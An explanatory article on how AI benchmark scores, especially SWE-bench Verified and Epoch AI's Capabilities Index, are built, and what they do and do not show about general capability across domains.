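# General AI Capability and Benchmark Scores in a Single Application

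## Models, applications and what a benchmark score describes

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and officials use those scores to judge how capable the model is. Many of the scores come from programming tasks, because a computer can check a program by running it.

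People draw conclusions about AI in general from such scores, or from their own experience with the same tools. A programmer whose coding assistant seems no better than it was six months ago (some have said in print that theirs got worse) concludes that AI has stalled. Someone else reads that new models are much better at code and concludes that they are better at everything. Both apply evidence from one use of AI to AI in general, and both treat a finished tool as if it were the model inside it. Either may be right, but how well the evidence supports them depends on how closely the tool's performance reflects the model's ability, and how closely ability at coding tracks ability at other tasks.

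### The parts of a coding agent

Claude Code is a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. A user might ask it to find out why a web page rejects valid passwords. Over the next few minutes, the tool reads the relevant files, changes a few lines and runs the program again.

The model is the trained network that turns input into output. In Claude Code, it is one of Anthropic's Claude models. The model cannot open a file or run a program without a scaffold, often called a harness. This is the software around the model that gives it tools, builds its context (the text the model receives at each step), handles errors and determines when to stop. When the model outputs a request to run a command, the scaffold runs the command and puts the result into the next input.

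A model together with its scaffold, settings and safeguards makes up a system, and a system that uses tools to work on a task over many steps is an agent. Users interact with systems, and most agent benchmarks test systems too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) define an agent as one model paired with one scaffold, so the same model in two scaffolds counts as two agents.

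Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between model and system was often ambiguous. They propose counting the trained parameters and their architecture as the model, and everything else as part of the system. Under this definition, the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before a user's request) is outside the model, although it can change the tool's behaviour a great deal. An assistant can therefore get better or worse overnight without any change to the trained network.

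An application is one use of a model, such as writing code. A task domain is a broad class of tasks, such as mathematics, software engineering or visual perception. Claude Code serves one application, while the same Claude model may translate letters or answer tax questions in another product. Benchmarks can be designed to measure performance in a single application or something much wider. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 18.5% set out to measure reasoning and 5.7% code generation. It describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. The score measures performance on the task, though people mostly care about the phenomenon.

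### One task from SWE-bench

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the coding benchmark with the most data behind it, from real software repairs. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They kept a change if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, and it also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks, each of which a person had already solved.

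One of them concerns SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints it as an example of a sound task. A user had given the expression (2*x)/(x-1) to a function called kernS and got an error, because the code used a variable before assigning it a value. An agent that attempts the task receives the text of the user's bug report and a copy of SymPy from before a human repaired it, but not the repair or the tests.

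The scaffold determines what happens next. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's page about its own runs of the benchmark, describes a simple loop. The opening prompt contains the issue, the repository, a list of tools and a budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The model produces one action, such as a command to search the files for kernS. The scaffold carries it out and returns the output with a reminder of the remaining budget, and the model produces the next action. For the SymPy bug, the actions might be to find the function, reproduce the error, edit some lines and try the user's expression again. Epoch AI cuts off network access during the run and deletes the project's history from after the issue, because it contains the human fix.

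The agent's edits form a patch, a list of lines to change. The evaluator applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set consists of tests that failed before the human repair and passed after it; for SymPy, the new test checks that kernS returns the right algebraic expression for the user's input. The second set consists of tests that passed both before and after the repair, and is there to detect patches that fix one thing but break another. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes. A clumsy repair that passes scores the same as a readable one. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) notes more generally that scores can reflect only the properties that the tests or rubrics check.

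The average codebase in the original set had 438,000 lines, and the average human fix changed about 33 lines. Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023, resolved only 1.96% of the issues.

### From 500 results to one percentage

The most commonly quoted version is SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released in August 2024. Its score is the number of tasks passed divided by the number attempted, so each task is worth 0.2 percentage points.

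The number of tasks used to calculate the score also varies. Epoch AI uses 484, because 16 do not run reliably on its machines, and it notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. The effect is probably small, since dropping the 16 tasks would move one model's published result from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Chance matters more. Models choose their output partly at random, and a small difference early in a run can send the agent down another path. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two scaffolds, at two settings for randomness, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times over all 500 tasks, which made 60,000 attempts. With nothing changed between runs, the highest and lowest scores for one combination lay between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Turning the randomness setting down to zero did not remove the variation. A steadier estimate averages over runs. If an agent makes m attempts at each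 of N tasks and succeeds c_i times on task i, then

score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i / m),

which is the average of the agent's success rates on the individual tasks.

That average doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks every time. An agent that always solves the same 250 of 500 tasks scores 50%, and so does one that solves every task half the time. Real agents fall somewhere in between. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested was the model DeepSWE-preview in the scaffold used to train it. Any of three figures could be taken as what this agent can do: it solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times.

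OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That six-point gain is as large as the largest spread between runs of a single unchanged agent. The comparison is rough, because that spread came from open models with lower scores, and averaging over several runs narrows it. Still, a gain of two or three points on one run could easily be luck. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

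### What SWE-bench Verified samples

To choose the 500 tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks from the original set. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them raised a serious objection. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests would reject correct solutions. The remaining tasks were a fairer test of the agents, but they were better defined than most programming work.

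In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) examined the benchmark's 500 tasks. Bug fixes make up 87% of them, feature requests 9%, and reorganisation of existing code the rest. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and five projects supply more than 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. All of the code is public, so models have very likely been trained on these projects, and perhaps on the fixes themselves.

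Most of the tasks are also short. The developers who screened them estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They gave only three tasks an estimate of more than four hours. These estimates may be too low. When the research organisation METR had engineers fix six of the tasks, four rated at less than 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though Brand and Denain say that six tasks are too few to settle the matter. OpenAI counts 45 tasks rated at more than an hour. An agent that failed all 45 and fixed everything else would score 91%, well above the best published result of early 2026.

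How Jimenez and colleagues gathered the tasks explains much of this. A change that comes with its own test and answers one clearly written report is usually a small, isolated repair. Designing a new program, or working out what a colleague meant by a vague request, rarely produces such a report and test. Brand and Denain conclude that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on their own, which is useful to know but covers much less than software engineering as a whole.

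### From a score to general capability

Educational testing has faced the same problem for decades, because exams are meant to measure more than the ability to answer their particular questions. In an influential answer, the testing theorist Michael Kane treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies his account to machine learning and concludes that more general conclusions need more evidence. For a coding agent, getting from a benchmark result to a statement about AI in general takes four steps.

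1. From the score to the system: a system that scores 80% can resolve issues of this kind about 80% of the time. Faulty tests break this link, and so does contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, both of which OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified.
2. From the system to the model: the result reflects what the trained network can do. The link breaks when a better scaffold, a larger token budget or a different setting produced the gain.
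3. From the model to skill in the application: a model that resolves these issues is good at programming. It breaks if everyday programming differs from the sampled tasks in ways that matter, or if code that passes the tests is not code that anyone would want to keep.
4. From that skill to general capability, meaning what a model's scores across many task domains have in common, estimated statistically. This fails if training raised the model's performance on code and did little for it elsewhere.

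Some evaluators design their tests to address one particular link. The SWE-bench team's full leaderboard ranks whole systems of any design, while a second view runs every model in the same minimal scaffold, with little more than a command line, so that differences between scores come mainly from the models. This helps with the link from system to model but not with the two after it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, is cautious about those two. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness in practice. It also calls capabilities "jagged" because leading systems wrote complex code but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

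*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) quotes Kane's summary that a chain of reasoning "is only as strong as its weakest link", so good evidence for one link cannot make up for weak evidence for another. The paper adds that different people usually study different links, and their findings may not combine. Suppose one team shows that a new model in a certain scaffold resolves 80% of issues, and another team showed a year earlier that coding scores rose and fell with mathematics scores. Both may be right, and the new model may still be mediocre at mathematics, because the second team studied older models in other scaffolds. Before using the two findings to infer that the new model is good at mathematics, someone has to check that the relation still holds.

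The programmer who thinks AI has stalled is relying on all four links, and the evidence is a few months with one tool, where a benchmark would have 500 tasks. If the assistant has in fact not improved, the cause may be its scaffold or the kind of bug this programmer usually gives it. The reader who expects models that code better to be better at everything may have good evidence for the first three links but still needs evidence for the last. That evidence has to come from the same models' scores in other domains, so more coding data will not help.

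## How scores from many domains are combined into one scale

Developers and independent testers publish scores for mathematics, science, programming and many other domains. The simplest way to combine them is to average the percentages. Suppose there are only two tests, an easy one and a hard one, and three models have these results:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Average of available scores |
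|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 73% | not run | 73% |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 57.5% |
| Newest | not run | 50% | 50% |

The averages rank the models in reverse order of capability. The middle model scored higher than the oldest on the easy test, the only one they both took, and the newest scored higher than the middle model on the hard test. The oldest model still has the highest average because nobody ran it on the hard test.

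Real data have far more gaps than this. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a full table. Testers seldom run new models on benchmarks that have become too easy, or old models on new benchmarks.

Even if every model had a score on every benchmark, a simple average would be a poor measure because benchmarks differ in difficulty. GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Two much later OpenAI models, o1 and o3, would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an early test of common sense. Including a test on which two models score about the same shrinks the difference between their averages. A simple average also gives more weight to domains with more tests.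 With five coding tests and one mathematics test, coding makes up five sixths of the total, whether or not anyone intended it.

### A weighted average with chosen weights

*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, describes an average that avoids some of these faults. The company runs each model on the same nine evaluations under the same conditions, so no scores are missing. It also publishes its weights. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The coding weight is split between FrontierCode 2.0, in which models make changes to open-source projects (15%), and Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks (10%).

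An evaluation's weight determines how much a gain on it raises the index. A gain of ten percentage points on FrontierCode raises the index by 1.5 points, while the same gain on GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long documents, raises it by 0.5. One evaluation, AA-Briefcase, compares pairs of answers and produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis converts the rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a gain of 100 Elo points raises the index by 0.75 points. These choices are reasonable, but other reasonable people would choose differently, and the data can't determine which choices are right. The categories also overlap. Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15%, is another evaluation that takes place at a command line, so command-line skill counts in two of the four categories.

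The choice of tests and weights also changes. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 brought in harder tests, and the top score fell from 73 to 50 or below, although the models were the same. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three evaluations with newer versions, removed one and moved weight towards agentic tasks. A score of 60 therefore means little without the version number, and an old model gets a comparable score only if someone runs it on the new tests. This hardly matters to a buyer comparing this month's models, but it makes the index a poor record of progress over several years.

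### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results themselves. Its method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The theory estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version, the probability that person i answers question j correctly is

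P(i,j) = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)),

where θ_i is the person's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test takers. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, has the same formula with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

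score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

- C_m is the capability of model m. Each model has one value for all benchmarks, and this value is its ECI.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, in the same units as capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%.
- α_b is the slope of benchmark b: how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes the difficulty.

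The curve is S-shaped because Ho and colleagues assumed that a benchmark score rises roughly in a straight line with capability, except where the benchmark is much too hard or much too easy for the model, and that the transitions between these ranges are gradual.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, which gives models unusual machine-learning problems to solve with code, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

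| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model at 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both benchmarks. On WeirdML that gives σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37), or 59%, and on ARC-AGI it gives σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97), or 72%. The last row shows how many ECI points it takes to go from 20% to 80%. This always requires a change of 2.77 inside the brackets of σ, so the number of points is 2.77 divided by the slope.

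The same ten-point rise in capability, from ECI 140 to 150, adds 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would therefore think that progress had been much faster than someone who followed only WeirdML would. Later the impressions would reverse, because at ECI 165 the formula gives 98% on ARC-AGI, which leaves almost no room for improvement, and 83% on WeirdML.

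### Comparing models that never took the same test

The formula can place the three models in the first table on one scale. For simplicity, let both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test a difficulty of 0. The oldest model scored 73% on the easy test, and σ(1) is 73%, so its capability is 1. The middle model scored 88%, and σ(2) is 88%, so its capability is 2. The middle model also scored 27% on the hard test, which is σ(−1), so the hard test's difficulty is one unit above the model's capability, at 3. The newest model scored 50% on the hard test, which is σ(0), so its capability equals the test's difficulty, 3.

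The models are now in the right order, and the oldest and newest are on one scale even though they have no test in common, because the middle model shares a test with each. The formula also gives expected values for scores missing from the table. For example, the oldest model's expected score on the hard test is σ(1 − 3), or 12%.

A link can also pass on errors. Suppose the middle model had seen some of the easy test's answers in training and would have scored 73% without them. Its capability would then be 1, the hard test's difficulty would be 2, and the newest model's capability would also be 2. Contamination in one model would have doubled the apparent distance between the two others. Real fits have many links between most benchmarks, which reduces the effect of such errors. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks for this reason. They also excluded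 the many agents built specially for SWE-bench Verified, which rarely have results on other benchmarks.

In the real fit, the slopes are also unknown and the results never agree perfectly, so a computer has to find the values of every C_m, D_b and α_b that together come closest to the observed scores.

### Why the scale needs two anchors

Scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units, so both have to be fixed some other way. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave each difference C_m − D_b, and so every predicted score, unchanged. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope would also leave the predictions unchanged.

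Ho and colleagues fixed the scale's zero point and unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scored about 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81. Epoch AI now anchors the scale to these two models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. These values were chosen for convenience, so a model at 160 is not 7% more capable than GPT-5, and Epoch AI may choose other anchors in future.

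### The present fit and its margins of error

The founding paper used the single set of values with the smallest squared errors. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each unknown and a probability for each part of the range. This fit starts from loose assumptions, such as that every capability from −50 to 50 on an internal scale is equally likely, and the benchmark scores then narrow the range. The fit does not use release dates, developers or computing power.

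The fit has to allow for scores that miss the curve. It treats each score as a random draw from a beta distribution, which only produces values between 0 and 1. The distribution is centred on the predicted score μ, and its standard deviation is

2s_b√(μ(1 − μ)),

where s_b is the amount of noise in benchmark b. If s_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points around a predicted score of 50%, 6 points around 90% and 2 points around 99%. Each benchmark has its own s_b, so an erratic benchmark has less influence on the result than a consistent one.

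A model qualifies if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores nearer the ends give little information about its capability. Its published ECI is the average of its range of plausible values, with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The intervals account for noise in the data but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

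The combined scale still depends on which benchmarks people choose to include. Epoch AI's overview lists 41. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their own set probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. They could have avoided the second problem with results for individual questions, but many benchmarks publish only totals. Some scores also depend on the scaffold used to run the model. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up, but many outside results come from different scaffolds.

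A high score in one application is also not enough for a high ECI. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a 2023 model trained for programming, had an ECI of 96 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. Llama 2-7B, a general-purpose model about a fifth of its size, had about the same ECI.

### A test against time horizons

Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale measured anything beyond the benchmarks used to build it by trying to predict METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models with published METR figures, then used the line to predict the time horizons of the rest.

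They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every model the average value. The combined scale reached 0.85. For comparison, they also made predictions from single benchmarks. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had enough models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reached 0.75. Six benchmarks did better than the combined scale, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but none of the six shared more than 13 models with METR's data, and a high R² is easier to get in a small sample.

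SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means its predictions were less accurate than predicting the average for every model. This is surprising because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, which a coding benchmark should predict well. The sample was again small, and one or two odd results among the held-out models can push R² below zero. Still, anyone who treats this benchmark as a summary of AI progress would expect the opposite result.

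A shared upward trend could, however, account for the whole R² of 0.85. Capability and time horizons have both risen steadily over the years, and any two things that rise together will predict each other, even if nothing else connects them. As a hypothetical example, suppose release date accounted for 92% of the variation in capability and 92% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and the remaining variation in the two were unrelated. The R² between them would then be 0.92 × 0.92, or 0.85. Ho and colleagues did not control for release date, and they chose the held-out models at random, so most of them had neighbours of a similar age among the models used to fit the line.

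The trend can't explain the whole gap between 0.85 and 0.62, though, since scores on single benchmarks also rise over time. Part of the gap probably comes from coverage. A single benchmark has a floor and a ceiling, so it can't separate the weakest models or the strongest ones, and it has fewer models in common with METR's data. The combined scale is meant to cover a wider range, so this is a real advantage, but it isn't the same as measuring some deeper ability. A stricter test would compare models released at about the same time. The ECI does distinguish between such models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano came out on the same day, and the smaller two score 146 and 141. We can't tell from the 0.85 whether time horizons follow those differences as closely as they follow the long trend.

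### Current scores and the trend since 2023

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the highest ECI so far, 174. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had 169. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly level with Fable 5.2. But Artificial Analysis' weighted index ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

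Small gaps between models' ECI scores are not very reliable, because the scores can change. GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166, three points below its later figure, when Lee reported on it in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others.

Epoch AI's analysis of models that held the record at release covers a longer period. The figures below are a selection from its data of 1 September 2026. The intervals come from an older procedure that repeated the fit on 500 resampled versions of the data.

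| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The record score rose by about 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 20 in the next 14 months. Epoch AI dates this acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. The record has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 points a year among other models.

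Extending the recent line to 12 November 2026 gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 came out that week and scored 174, just inside the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. Some of that lead may come from refitting, given how far GPT-6 Astra's score moved, but these figures show no sign of a slowdown.

### Whether an ECI point is always the same size

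Saying that progress has sped up or slowed down assumes that a point represents the same increase in capability everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has shown this for the ECI or any other measure of AI. Temperature has a proper unit, so it makes sense to ask whether a room warmed by as much in the second hour as in the first. School marks have no such unit. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but the marks don't establish that the difference in their ability is the same as the difference between pupils who score 4 and 2.

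In the ECI, the distances between models depend on the S-curve, a logistic function that makes the step from 27% to 50% worth one unit and the step from 50% to 88% worth two. A different curve would give different distances, and the data may not be enough to determine which curve is right. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with a flat floor and ceiling, and it fitted as well as the S-curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. Lewis regards the choice of curve as a minor problem because the broad picture would change little with a different one. Even replacing each model's ECI with its rank changes little, since ECI and rank have a correlation of about 0.97.

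His larger worry is that benchmarks change along with the models, because people design new ones to separate the current leaders. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores would rise as quickly on the new benchmarks as on the old ones, and a chart of them would look like steady progress. The ECI formula can distinguish such a slowdown from steady progress only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has exactly the same shape, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

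Lewis applies this to the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around that time, and they leaned towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. In his analysis, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration, but this may not be independent confirmation, because METR also joined a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and its trend steepens near the point where the two sets meet. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a single benchmark that stayed the same throughout.

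Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive", and it has other explanations. The newer benchmarks may separate models more sharply, in which case the fit handles them correctly. The older ones may look shallow only because most models in the data score near the ceiling on them.

Epoch AI agrees with part of the objection. It says in its FAQ that the scale is arbitrary, that a single ECI value has no meaning on its own, and that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to it. But it maintains that the scale is linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and that a change in the slope of the trend means faster or slower progress.

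An ECI point has a concrete meaning within the formula. A gain of ten points anywhere on the scale multiplies a model's odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2.2 on WeirdML. Anyone can check such predictions against new results. The trend is also fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the scale 100 times, the median rate of progress was 0.54 of their units a year, compared with 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

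That check doesn't address Lewis's main point. A random selection of benchmarks contains the same mixture of older, shallower tests and newer, steeper ones as the full set, so any distortion from the mixture would appear in every refit. The scale is also based on the odds of success on benchmark questions, and equal steps in those odds may not be equal steps in what a reader means by capability. Ho and colleagues ran into this problem when they included older models. On their scale, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was one and a half to two times as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found it smaller. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that the sparse data on early models had distorted the fit. Lewis's explanation is that the distances on the scale were never reliable.

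The dispute affects some uses of the ECI much more than others. The claim that progress more than doubled in speed after September 2024 depends on the scale having equal units, so the size of that change is uncertain. Equal units are not needed to show that Fable 5.2 is more capable than GPT-5, or to find out whether models that improve at coding also improve elsewhere, which depends on how well a single number predicts scores in different domains. Refitting the scale with only benchmarks older than the models they score would test the acceleration more directly, because nobody could have designed those benchmarks around the models' strengths.

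## Whether the scores reflect one ability or several

A single number for all domains, such as the ECI, is useful only if models that do well in one domain also tend to do well in the others, and they generally do. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation across the pairs was 0.73, where 1 means that both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 means that the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

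Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch's notes on the analysis swap these two figures, apparently by mistake. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on benchmarks in other categories as in the same category. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an older study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation was also 0.73.

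For someone who has only a coding score, the size of the errors matters more. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares SWE-bench with GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, for 34 models up to March 2026. The correlation is 0.72, and the best straight line is

GPQA score = 46.4 + 0.513 × SWE-bench score,

so a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench should score about 87% on GPQA. When the line had to predict the models of a company left out of the fit, it missed by about 9 points on average. On this line, it takes an 18-point difference in coding scores to change the expected science score by 9 points. A coding score can thus separate a strong model from a weak one in science, but it is little help in choosing between two models whose coding scores are close.

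### Old and new models in one sample

Part of this agreement may come from the general rise in scores over the years, as with the time-horizon predictions. Suppose three models from 2023 and three from 2026 take a coding test and a mathematics test. Within each year, the best model at coding is the worst at mathematics and the worst at coding is the best at mathematics, so the rank correlation is −1. If every 2026 model beats every 2023 model on both tests, the rank correlation over all six models is +0.54.

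Epoch AI warns that differences in model age raise the correlations it reports. The models with METR time horizons range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models released so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so age raises its correlations much less.

Differences in size have the same effect. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ranked openly available models on six benchmarks. Scores on MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories) had a correlation of about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a subset of 188 mostly well-known models. Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to the different mix of model sizes in the two groups.

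The general rise in scores over time doesn't explain all of the agreement between benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) took 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks and measured how far each score was above or below normal for the model's release date. This adjustment lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71, so a model that scored above normal for its date on one benchmark usually did so on the others too. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) similarly adjusted for model size on 19 kinds of reasoning task, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer's sample is very small, but both results suggest that something besides age or size makes the scores agree.

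### Principal components and "Claudiness"

Psychologists have argued about such correlations since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, lay behind them all. A common way to look for a general factor of this kind is principal component analysis, which works as follows:

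1. Put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and subtract each column's average.
2. Give each benchmark a weight, and choose the weights so that the weighted sum of scores differs as much as possible from model to model. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always win.) This sum is the first component.
3. Among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first component, find the one that differs most from model to model. This is the second component, and further components follow in the same way.

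With two benchmarks on a common scale and a correlation of r, the first component is their sum, and it accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance, the total variation in the scores. The second component, their difference, accounts for the rest. If r is 0.73, the first component's share is 86.5%. With ten benchmarks that all have this correlation with one another, it falls to 76%. When correlations are equally strong, studies with fewer benchmarks therefore tend to report a larger general factor. Krakauer's first component accounts for 90% of the variance on five benchmarks, or 77% after the adjustment for release date. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses a closely related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and its single factor accounts for 75%.

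Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the method to the ECI's data, limited to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explains about half of the variance. Every benchmark has a positive weight, and the weights are fairly even, at 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so a model gets a high value on this component by doing well on nearly every benchmark.

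The second component is much weaker, barely larger than one would expect from random numbers in a table of the same shape. Its largest positive weights are for agentic tasks, such as simulated office work and operating a computer, and it has negative weights for two vision tests and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The analyst described it as roughly good at agentic tasks, bad at vision and perhaps bad at mathematics, until a colleague recognized the pattern as Claude. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

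The method may partly explain this pattern. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, its estimated scores will resemble theirs, which would make the family look more distinctive than it is.

### Separate indices for coding and mathematics

A domain-specific ECI tests for such strengths and weaknesses more directly. The calculation, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general ECI, removes every benchmark outside the domain, and finds the capability value that best fits the model's remaining scores. Suppose a coding benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 73% on it would have a coding ECI of 160 based on that score alone, because σ(0.1 × (160 − 150)) is 73%. If its general ECI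 is 155, it is better at coding than you would expect from its overall record.

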